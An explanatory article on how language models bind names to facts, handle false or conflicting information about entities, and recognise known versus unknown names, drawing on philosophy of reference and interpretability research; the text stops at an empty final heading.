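# How language models keep track of named entities when the information about them is false or inconsistent

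## Entities, names and conflicting information

A named entity is a particular person, place, organisation, work or event identified by name. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write about named entities, and some of the text they learn from or receive with a question is outdated, contradictory or false. For example, a prompt might say "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon" and then ask for her birthplace. Curie was born in Warsaw, as many biographies record. A model may answer Warsaw, answer Lisbon or point out the contradiction. If it answers Lisbon, the error may be limited to one fact about Curie, or the model may be confusing her with somebody else, or it may accept whatever a prompt asserts about any name, real or not.

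### Three kinds of failure

The mildest of these outcomes is an attribute error. An attribute is a fact about an entity, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters, and an attribute error is a false statement about the right entity. For example, a model makes an attribute error if it gives Curie's birthplace as Lisbon but otherwise describes her correctly, as the scientist who discovered polonium and radium.

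A wrong-entity error attributes to one entity a fact about another, often one with the same or a similar name. Suppose the model answers that Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1897 and shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband. All of that is true of her daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie. The answer "Paris" alone would not reveal the mix-up, because a model could also simply be wrong about the mother's birthplace. The follow-up answers reveal it because they all fit the daughter. An experiment that asks only one question per entity will usually fail to distinguish the two errors.

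Names can cause confusion because many of them have more than one bearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* gives the example of Zera Yacob, a name shared by a seventeenth-century philosopher and a fifteenth-century emperor of Ethiopia. Someone who has heard of both men probably tells them apart by a short description of each. A description may distinguish one bearer from some of the others but not all of them. "The Roman author" separates Marcus Tullius Cicero from the town of Cicero, Illinois, but not from his younger brother Quintus, who also wrote. One bearer can also have several names. A reader who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus can learn something about Hesperus and fail to apply it to Phosphorus. Researchers create the same situation for models by training them on text that gives a known entity an invented name, called an alias.

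A model can also treat an invented entity as real. If a prompt mentions a fictitious assistant of Curie's and the model supplies his thesis topic and year of death, it is making up details about someone who never existed, not misdescribing a real person. The form of a name doesn't show whether its bearer exists. "Santa Claus" and "Sherlock Holmes", both examples from an older entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appear to refer to someone just as the name of a living politician does. Experimenters therefore compare a model's answers about real names with its answers about made-up ones.

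Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on what the user wants. If a passage says Curie was born in Lisbon and the user asks what birthplace it gives, Lisbon is the right answer. A novelist who has moved Curie's childhood to Portugal also wants the model to keep to that version.

### Where a model's facts come from

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words or fragments of words. "Paris" may be a single token, while a rarer name such as "Skłodowska", Curie's surname at birth, may take several. During training, as Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, describes it, the model learns to predict the probability of a token from the text around it. Training does this by adjusting the weights, the numbers inside the model that turn a stretch of text into probabilities. The prompt is the text that the finished model receives: the user's question, any instructions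 from the developer and any attached documents. To produce an answer, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. At each step the model computes

p(next token | prompt and answer so far; weights)

and a fact about Curie can enter this expression in two places. Parametric knowledge is what training has stored in the weights. Contextual knowledge is what the prompt supplies. With no false sentence in front of it, a model that completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw" draws on its weights. With the Lisbon sentence added, the weights are the same but the text to the left has changed, and the probability of "Lisbon" can rise. For that to happen in the right way the model must connect the city to Curie and not to some other person in the prompt, and researchers call this internal link between a name and the facts stated about it a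 binding.

After the main training, developers can change a model's weights by finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective body of text or feedback. Companies use finetuning to make answers more helpful and less harmful. Researchers also use it to plant beliefs. In synthetic document finetuning, they train a model on machine-generated documents, all written on the assumption that a chosen claim is true.

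Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search step fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Augenstein (2025) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that continual retraining is expensive and that editing single facts in the weights can unintentionally alter others. Retrieval avoids both problems, but it also lets anyone whose page the search step fetches put sentences about Curie into the prompt.

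### Kinds of knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction among these sources. The Lisbon prompt contradicts the weights, which Augenstein calls a context-memory conflict. Researchers often create such conflicts by entity substitution, replacing the correct answer in a passage with another entity. If a search step returns one page that gives Warsaw and another that gives Lisbon, the conflict is between documents, and it exists even if the model's training text never mentioned Curie. The weights can also contain contradictory information. Some training text describes Curie as Polish and some as French, and a model trained on both may answer differently depending on how a question is worded. Augenstein calls this intra-memory conflict and describes the result as uncertainty and instability in the model.

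Information in a prompt can contradict a model's weights and still be correct. If a company has replaced its chief executive since the model's training ended, for example, an up-to-date document will conflict with what the model learned. A model that always followed its prompt would name the right executive but give the wrong answer about Curie, and one that always relied on its weights would do the reverse.

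DynamicQA, a set of questions published in 2024 by Augenstein's group, separates static facts, which have one possible answer, from facts that change over time and facts that depend on the viewpoint. The group gave models passages that contradicted the stored answer and measured how far the distribution of answers moved. It moved more for static facts, the opposite of what one might expect. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to the passage more consistently than its popularity, which earlier systems had used to decide when to retrieve. Curie's birthplace is a static fact, so this evidence suggests that a false passage would displace it more easily than a changeable fact, although the models tested are now old.

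Planted contradictions are also a poor guide to how often conflicts arise in practice. The same group assembled DRUID, a collection of real claims paired with real evidence from the web, and found that the evidence rarely contradicted the model and that artificial datasets had exaggerated the effect of such contradictions. Experiments with altered passages can still show how a model responds to a conflict, which matters most when someone has created the conflict on purpose.

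### How a name survives false beliefs

"Marie Curie was born in Lisbon" is a false statement about Curie only if the name still stands for Curie. Philosophers call this relation between a name and the thing it stands for reference. An older theory, descriptivism, holds that reference depends on what the speaker believes. Sider's *Kripke against Descriptivism* sets out a version in which a speaker associates a cluster of properties with a name, and the name refers to whichever single object has most of them, though some properties may count for more than others.

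The philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this theory with a story about Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose a man named Schmidt did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Many people know nothing about Gödel except that he discovered the proof. In the story, Schmidt fits that description, so descriptivism implies that these people have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they were plainly talking about Gödel and were wrong about him. If he is right, fitting the description does not determine who the name refers to.

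Not everyone shares this intuition. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses work by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich, who argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. Stanley grants that the finding, if correct, would inform one branch of semantics, but sees little wider significance in it. Kripke also used real examples. Speaks (2005), in *Kripke's attack on descriptivism*, recounts one in which many people think Einstein invented the atomic bomb, but do not refer to Oppenheimer when they use Einstein's name.

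Kripke's own account replaces the description with a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby, their friends start using the name, and it spreads to people who have never met the bearer and could not identify him. Each person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same individual as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention and so starts a new chain.

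In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) describe a speaker who knows even less. Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano before reading a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His only substantive belief about Peano is therefore false, though it is true of Gödel. Yet when Luke texts a friend that Peano proved the theorem, he still refers to Peano and says something false about him. This is a wrong-entity error because it credits Peano with Gödel's proof.

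### Whether a model's own words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen then ask whether a language model that produced Luke's sentence would be referring to Peano. If ants crossing the sand at a picnic left a trail in the shape of that sentence, they would not be making a mistake about Peano. Sceptics think language models are like the ants, because a model trained on text has only encountered strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote those strings and used "Peano" to refer to Peano, and that this history may be enough for the name to refer when a model produces it. They do not claim to have decisive proof. For them, the central question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense, and they leave open whether it can have even an implicit intention to use names as that community does.

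In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag gives the most direct reply, denying that history alone can fix reference. The history of the word "water" leads back to H2O, but oxygen was present wherever H2O was, so that history cannot explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. For personal names, he relies on Kripke's condition that the speaker at every link of the chain must intend to keep the reference. Ostertag accepts that model output could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

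Koch assumes that models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions, but argues that they can still inherit the reference of proper names from their training data. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the more modest possibility that a model's words refer in the way a photocopy's do, by borrowing from an original that a person wrote. On their account, if a simple program swaps names in existing sentences and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", that sentence is false but meaningful. Names that a model invents for new objects are harder to explain this way, because no earlier text used them for those objects.

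The photocopy view seems the least vulnerable to Ostertag's objection, because the human author has already settled what the word stands for before the machine copies it. The view also lets us call a model's answer about Marie Curie true or false, because people have written about her under that name for more than a century.

### What experiments can measure

Experimenters can examine a model's answers, the probabilities it assigns to them, and its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Answers are the easiest to collect but the least detailed. Suppose "Warsaw" has a probability of 95 per cent without the Lisbon sentence and 55 per cent with it. The most likely answer is the same in both cases, and only the probabilities show how close the false sentence came to changing it. Augenstein's group measures such shifts. It also detects conflicts within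 a model's weights by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how much the meaning of the answers varies.

Activations can show which of several meanings a model has assigned to a word. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", in which "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. In BERT, an early language model, the internal vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense, so a researcher can often infer the sense from the vector. The output probabilities also give some indication of the sense, since the names of other birds should become more likely when the kiwi is a bird. A reader without access to either can usually tell from the neighbouring sentences. The same methods apply to a name shared by two people, such as Zera Yacob.

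Tracing an answer to particular parts of the model is less reliable. Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons in the layers where earlier researchers thought a model stored its knowledge, and the predictions barely changed. The group suspects that other weights carry much of the information.

No such measurement settles Ostertag's disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen. An experimenter might find that a model's internal vector for "Peano" encodes only the proof of incompleteness. But Luke also associates only that proof with the name, and his word still refers to Peano because of where he got it.

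## How a model connects names to facts within a prompt

If a prompt mentions Marie Curie, her husband, her daughter and several colleagues, the model needs a separate link between name and facts, called a binding, for each person. Researchers study binding mostly with artificial prompts about people identified only by a first name. The model's weights contain nothing about these people, so a correct answer has to come from the prompt.

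### Four people and one question

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses an example in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.

The model processes this prompt in a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, lets a token draw only on the tokens to its left. The model can therefore add information about Ann to the vector for "ale" and information about Tim to the vector for "tea". The question then repeats Tim's name. At the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, it first gathers a signal that identifies what to look for. In Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, this signal builds up in layers 16 to 18. In later layers, attention uses the signal to find "tea" and copy it to the output.

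In an early account of the signal, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, called a binding ID. Ann and ale might share label 1, and Tim and tea label 4. To answer a question about Tim, the model looks for the attribute with Tim's label. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the stored vectors of two attributes. The model still matched each attribute with its original partner, because the label had moved with the vector. Later studies, reviewed in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), interpreted the label as a number that the model gives each pair in the order it reads them.

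### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order numbers alone do not explain how models answer once the list gets longer. They describe three mechanisms that work side by side:

- The positional mechanism goes by the group's place in the list. Tim is in the fourth clause, so the model returns the food or drink from the fourth clause.
- The lexical mechanism goes by the name in the question and returns whatever the prompt pairs with "Tim".
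- The reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to the answer word, "tea", provided that the word occurs in the prompt.

A model would need a pointer to answer a question such as "Who loves tea?" when "Tim" comes before "tea" in the prompt. Attention carries information only forward, so the vector for "Tim" contains nothing about tea that a search could match. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When "tea" recurs in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it to "Tim". Blocking attention from the repeated word to its first occurrence, and to the token just after that, cut accuracy to 6 per cent. The model does not need to retrieve a pointer from an earlier word for questions that rely on the lexical mechanism. Its accuracy on these stayed at 90 per cent even when the name in the question could not receive information from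 any of the names and objects before it.

On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the vector at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it in the same place while the model was processing the first prompt. The answer then depends on what the transplanted vector contains:

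| Information that the model uses from the second prompt | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second clause | jam |
| Lexical: the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the vector might have contained the answer itself and not a pointer to it. To test this, the team changed Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which does not occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" after the same transplant, but it did when the team made the transplant one layer later, after retrieval. At the earlier layer, the vector must have contained a pointer, which could not retrieve cod from a prompt that did not mention it.

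### Why the middle of a list is hardest

The team ran these swaps on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion weights, using lists of up to 20 groups. They tested all nine models on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival, and tested two of the models on eight more tasks, with subjects ranging from laboratory experiments to entries in a Python program.

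In earlier studies with two or three groups, the positional mechanism had explained the answers well. In a list of 20 groups, it still dominated for the first and last, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2b's answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from a group close to the transplanted position. For example, a signal for the ninth person might produce the food of the eighth or tenth. Where the positional mechanism was unreliable, the model relied on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, mostly the lexical one when the answer came last in its clause, as "tea" does, and mostly the reflexive one when it came first.

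Gur-Arieh and colleagues put this into a formula that gives each group *i* in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and the w terms are the signals' strengths. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour exactly one group. The positional signal is a bell curve, N, whose width σ grows towards the middle of the list, so it also favours neighbouring groups. The team fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b and compared its predictions with the model's actual probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The formula scored 0.95. A version that used only the positional signal, pointing to a single group, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups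 as equally likely.

The swaps make the signals point to different answers, so the low score does not mean that the model gets half of such questions wrong. When the team made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated. If the transplanted name or answer did not occur in the first prompt, the model relied on the positional signal alone and often chose a neighbouring group.

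To separate the effect of text length from that of the number of groups, the team padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list with sentences that mention no people or objects. The results still varied with the number of groups. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The team suggests that this may explain why models overlook material in the middle of long prompts. Varying the phrasing of the clauses among 12 patterns made no difference.

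A blurred position would cause a recognisable error in which the model gives Curie a fact about the person just before or after her. This is an inference from the transplants. In an undisturbed prompt, the other two mechanisms will often prevent the error.

Some sentences make it hard for a model to connect names to facts, even in a short prompt. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives this example: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." To work out that Bob prepares drinks, a model must connect both people to the single word "food" in different ways, then do the same for "drinks". GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other models struggled with such sentences, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them.

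In Qwen3-32B, Bogdan and Lindsey found that the vector for one token often contained traits of both the current character and the previous one. The model used the previous character's traits to work out who came next in a list or whether two neighbours had opposite traits, but not to answer a direct question about who had which trait. The older models' difficulty is therefore not simply a failure to store the information. How the newer models get around this difficulty is unknown, and the balance of mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured may not hold for them.

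### Facts that change partway through a prompt

Ann's taste in drinks stays the same throughout the example, but other facts can change within a prompt, such as when it reports both the appointment and the resignation of a company's chief executive. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test for such changes that became widely used. A prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, then up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. The model has to state what a particular box contains.

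They built the test after re-examining an earlier experiment with beakers of coloured liquid. That experiment seemed to show that models' internal vectors encoded the final state of about three-quarters of the beakers, but most of those beakers had either never changed or ended up empty. In the cases that required tracking, the success rate was 3 per cent.

On the new test, GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. After seven changes, a version of GPT-3.5 still listed a box's exact contents in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-3.5 had been trained on large amounts of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that following variables through a program had taught it to track objects. With Toshniwal, they investigated this idea in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which extends the test to the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama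 2 model families.

A model that answers correctly might have updated its record of every box as it read, or it might have searched the prompt for relevant sentences only after reaching the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal vectors, on the last token of the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box the question was about reached an accuracy of nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing.

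Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel at the last token, rather than working through them one by one after reading the question. If it worked through them one by one, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they were not.

A probe can miss information that a model stores in another form, but Oh and Demberg (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* by intervening in the model's computation. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and an instruction then swaps their contents. The four Gemma and Llama models they studied appear to leave the original pairs in place. When the question is about Box R, the model replaces R's label with S's and retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned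 it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for the full model.

Waiting for the question does no harm if the model then combines the sentences correctly. Tang and colleagues found that it often fails to when something leaves a box. The model marks the word for the object with a "remove tag", which makes the object less likely to appear in any answer, whichever box the question concerns. When the team erased the tag at the object's name, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. Kim and Schuster's test does not expose this shortcut, because each object occurs in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which it should fail, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out:

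| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt removes "the hat" from Box 0, where there is none. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures with the hat and the pill, which suggests that the tag caused most of them. It fixed only 24 per cent of the smaller model's failures with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model hardly ever made that mistake, so the shortcut does not lead every model to make the same errors. The larger model still had difficulty with many changes in a row. After two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B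 listed a box's contents correctly in 91 per cent of cases when the box had changed once and 57 per cent when it had changed seven times.

### Small changes of wording

The box prompts state every fact in a plain sentence, but in conversation a fact about a person may depend on a "didn't" or an "or" in somebody's reply. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested whether models notice such details. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage and is told he didn't. The altered version changes the reply to "he did". Other alterations swap two objects, replace one object with another, change a number, turn "all" into "some" or "and" into "or", or add an implausible detail. Only some alterations reverse the correct yes-or-no answer. The team wrote 500 conversations by hand from 77 originals and produced 2,114 more with GPT-4's help.

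On the handwritten set, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 71 per cent of the questions about original conversations and the same share of those about altered ones. It got an original and all of its variants right in only 43 per cent of cases. The best of the ten models, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 49 per cent. The altered conversations were therefore no harder than the originals on average, but a model that answered correctly about one version often answered incorrectly about another.

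Not all of this is a failure to track entities. A model fails a whole set if it gets any variant wrong, so the stricter score would be lower even if its errors were random. Many models also tended to answer "no". GPT-3.5 was right on 94 per cent of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 53 per cent of those whose answer was "yes". The scoring also assumes that "some" means "not all" and that "or" means "not both", which are conventions of conversation, not logic.

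A narrower test in the same paper used questions about the people and objects in progressively longer stretches of 15 conversations. GPT-3.5 scored 86 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 85 per cent, while the smallest Llama model scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on the machine-generated conversations raised the share of handwritten sets it got entirely right from 49 to 59 per cent. All ten models are small or old by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to the newest systems. The gap between the two scores is still a reason to test a false claim about a person in several wordings.

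### Reordered, repeated and contradictory statements

None of these experiments planted a falsehood about a real person. The following predictions about corrupted prompts are inferences from the mechanisms.

Reordering whole clauses should do little damage. If someone shuffles the sentences about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim, the model numbers them in their new order, and all three mechanisms still link Tim to tea. The shuffle matters more in a long list if it moves Tim from the end to the middle, where the model tracks his position less precisely and depends on the other two signals. A document that names 20 people in one sentence and their birthplaces in the next is more fragile, because only the order links each person to a city. If one city is missing, the model may give everyone after the gap the wrong birthplace. The lexical mechanism cannot correct this, because no clause pairs a name with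 the right city.

The lexical mechanism has trouble with repeated names. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used each name only once per prompt. If one clause pairs Ann with ale and another pairs Ann with jam, her name matches both clauses, whether they describe one person or two. The positional mechanism could tell the clauses apart, but a question with only "Ann" in it does not indicate which position to use. The reverse question, "Who loves jam?", should be easier because the pointer stored at "jam" leads to a single clause. If both clauses pair Ann with ale, the repetition should be harmless because both matches lead to the same word.

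Suppose a prompt says in one sentence that Curie was born in Warsaw and in another that she was born in Lisbon. The prompt then pairs her name with both cities, and the model's answer may depend on where the sentences appear. Positional signals are strongest at the two ends of a list, so the false sentence should have more influence there than in the middle. The answer should also depend on whether the question asks for the city or the person. A model that answers "Warsaw" when asked where Curie was born may still answer "Curie" when asked who was born in Lisbon, because hers is the only name paired with that city. An experimenter who asked only the second question would overestimate how far the false claim had displaced the true one.

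An explicit correction could cause a different error. If a prompt states that Curie was not born in Lisbon but that one of her colleagues was, a model that treats the denial like the removal of an object from a box might suppress "Lisbon" for the colleague too. Tang and colleagues tested such removals, not denials, so this prediction still needs an experiment.

Binding does not depend on whether a statement is true. If Lisbon is the only birthplace that the prompt gives for Curie, all three mechanisms will retrieve Lisbon, and a different answer can come only from information about her stored in the model's weights.

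## How a name calls up stored facts inside the model

If a prompt contains only the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", the model has no binding to use and must retrieve the answer, "Warsaw", from its weights.

### From the name to the answer

Each layer of a model has two parts. Attention consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own way of choosing which earlier tokens to read. A feed-forward network then processes the vector at each token separately. Together they recall a fact in three steps:

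1. Early attention heads combine the pieces of the name at its last token. "Curie" alone could also stand for Pierre or Irène, so the vector there needs information from "Marie".
2. Early feed-forward networks add facts that the model associates with the whole name. The vector at "Curie" may now contain information about physics, Poland and the Nobel Prize, even though the question is only about a birthplace.
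3. Later attention heads, working at the last token of the prompt, read the vector at "Curie" and copy the requested attribute to the place where the answer begins.

Researchers developed this account between 2022 and 2024. Meng and colleagues linked recall to the tokens of the name and to the early feed-forward networks. Nanda and colleagues then described how a model combines the tokens of a name, and Geva and colleagues identified attention heads that extract attributes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) repeated Nanda's approach on two newer models, the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and found a similar circuit.

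Using activation patching, a method similar to the transplants by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they copied a single vector, or the output of a single head, from a prompt about an entity with facts stored in the model into a matching prompt about an entity without them. They then measured how far this restored the first prompt's prediction. In the smaller model, the same two heads, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, extracted attributes for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

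Patching shows that the copied vector is enough to restore the answer in that prompt. It doesn't show which weights store the fact, because the vector contains only what earlier layers have retrieved. The neuron removals by Augenstein's group suggest that where a fact is stored is less certain than how it moves through the model.

Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Yu and colleagues that recall fails when a model either adds too little information at the name or later fails to extract the right attribute. If the model adds too little information at Curie's name, it should get most questions about her wrong. If only the extraction fails, it might give the wrong birthplace and still describe her discoveries correctly.

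### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model also runs these steps on a name it has never met, and it may then produce a plausible attribute with nothing behind it. To find out whether the model detects the difference, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's vector *x* as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

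x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* is the strength of that direction in this vector, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers can then work out what a feature represents from the texts where its strength is above zero.

The team took players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for their attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The team discarded the cases in between. This sorting is imperfect, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or know an entity only for something else. For each feature, the team then computed

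separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and looked for features that scored well on all four types of entity. The best ones were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off around layer 9 of the smaller model. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names also responded more often to 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

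To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team added a multiple of a feature's direction to the vector at the name, a technique called steering. They used versions of the models that Google had finetuned for conversation, which sometimes decline to answer because they lack information. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model invented details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, after at first declining to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

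Steering alone shows only that adding a large vector along the unknown-name direction can cause a refusal, and the added vector here was about twice as long as the one it altered. The team therefore also changed the weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. The autoencoders were trained on the model before its conversational finetuning, so the finetuning apparently repurposed an existing signal.

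The features also influence recall. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the attribute-extracting heads attend less to the name, even for known entities, and boosting the known-name feature made them attend more. The model relied less on these features when asked directly whether it knew an entity. It tended to answer "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the features changed its answers only slightly.

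### When recognition goes wrong

Anthropic found a related circuit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model refuses by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. Michael Jordan's name suppresses it, so the model answers "basketball" when asked about his sport, but it declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

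A familiar name can suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the requested fact. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper in his field that other people had written. The model made this wrong-entity error without any misleading text in the prompt. Known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. However, the circuit is only part of the explanation. Boosting the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

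The forum post describes a small experiment, not peer reviewed, on the version of Gemma 2 2B with no conversational finetuning, which does not refuse by default. For "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model gave "golf" a probability of 12.1 per cent and "basketball" 3.4 per cent. The experimenter then added to the Batkin prompt 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding them at twice their normal strength raised "basketball" to 12.5 per cent and made it the top answer. At five times their normal strength, the probability of "basketball" fell to 1.6 per cent and the predictions no longer made sense.

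The post presents this as evidence that entity-recognition features can cause a model to invent facts. But the copied features were specific to Jordan and probably included information about his sport, so the result may have more to do with transferring that sport to Batkin than with making Batkin seem familiar. Removing the features from the Jordan prompt showed little, because removing the same number of random features did similar damage. The experimenter also removed the 106 features that Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein shared and the unknown names lacked, with little effect. Recognition in this model seems to depend on many features rather than a small common set.

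Two papers from 2026 looked for features that accompany wrong answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a dictionary of 32,768 features in one small model. A single feature, which produces the first word of the model's refusals, accounted for the causal effect on refusal. The search found no general feature for wrong answers. The features most associated with them reflected the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of the answer.

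*HalluSAE* (2026) reports features tied to narrower types of error. Two were active in answers that substituted a wrong number, and two others in answers that replaced one entity with another. This is compatible with there being no general marker, since a model could have separate signals for different mistakes. However, replacing an entity in an answer is not always a wrong-entity error, since answering "Lisbon" instead of "Warsaw" may be only an attribute error.

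### Reaching a fact through an indirect mention

People often ask about an entity without naming it in the question itself. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) tests whether a model can still find the fact. In one prompt, a person travels to a country on business and has to fill in forms for the local government. The question is which official language they should use. The model has to work out which country is meant and then retrieve its language from the weights.

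The team compared such prompts with direct questions about the same 1,742 facts, which covered nine relations, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters. They tested nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The travellers' names were invented and did not appear in any of several large text collections, so the models could not associate them with real people.

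Accuracy was lower for indirect questions in all five languages. It fell most on questions about capitals, headquarters and native languages, and hardly changed on questions about continents, perhaps because there are so few possible answers. Indirect wording sometimes improved accuracy on questions about manufacturers. The loss was smaller in the larger Llama and Gemma models, but size made less difference in the Qwen family.

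The models could still retrieve most of the facts, however, and answered 74 to 80 per cent of the English questions correctly when the travellers had common English names. Transliterated Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese names typically changed the score by no more than about one percentage point, so the difficulty seems to come from the intervening story rather than the traveller's name.

These scores do not show which internal step fails. A model might retrieve the wrong country, fail to recall its language, or continue the story without beginning with the expected words, as the scoring rule required. The prompts still named the country, so the model could gather facts about it before reaching the question.

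Another kind of indirect question doesn't name the relevant entity, such as "Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?" The model has to retrieve Warsaw before it can retrieve the river. According to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Geva's group found that larger models tend to use the first half of their layers to extract a single fact, however many layers they have. That leaves only the second half for finding the river. If the model first writes "Warsaw", it can use all its layers again to retrieve the river from that name.

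### Memory heads and context heads

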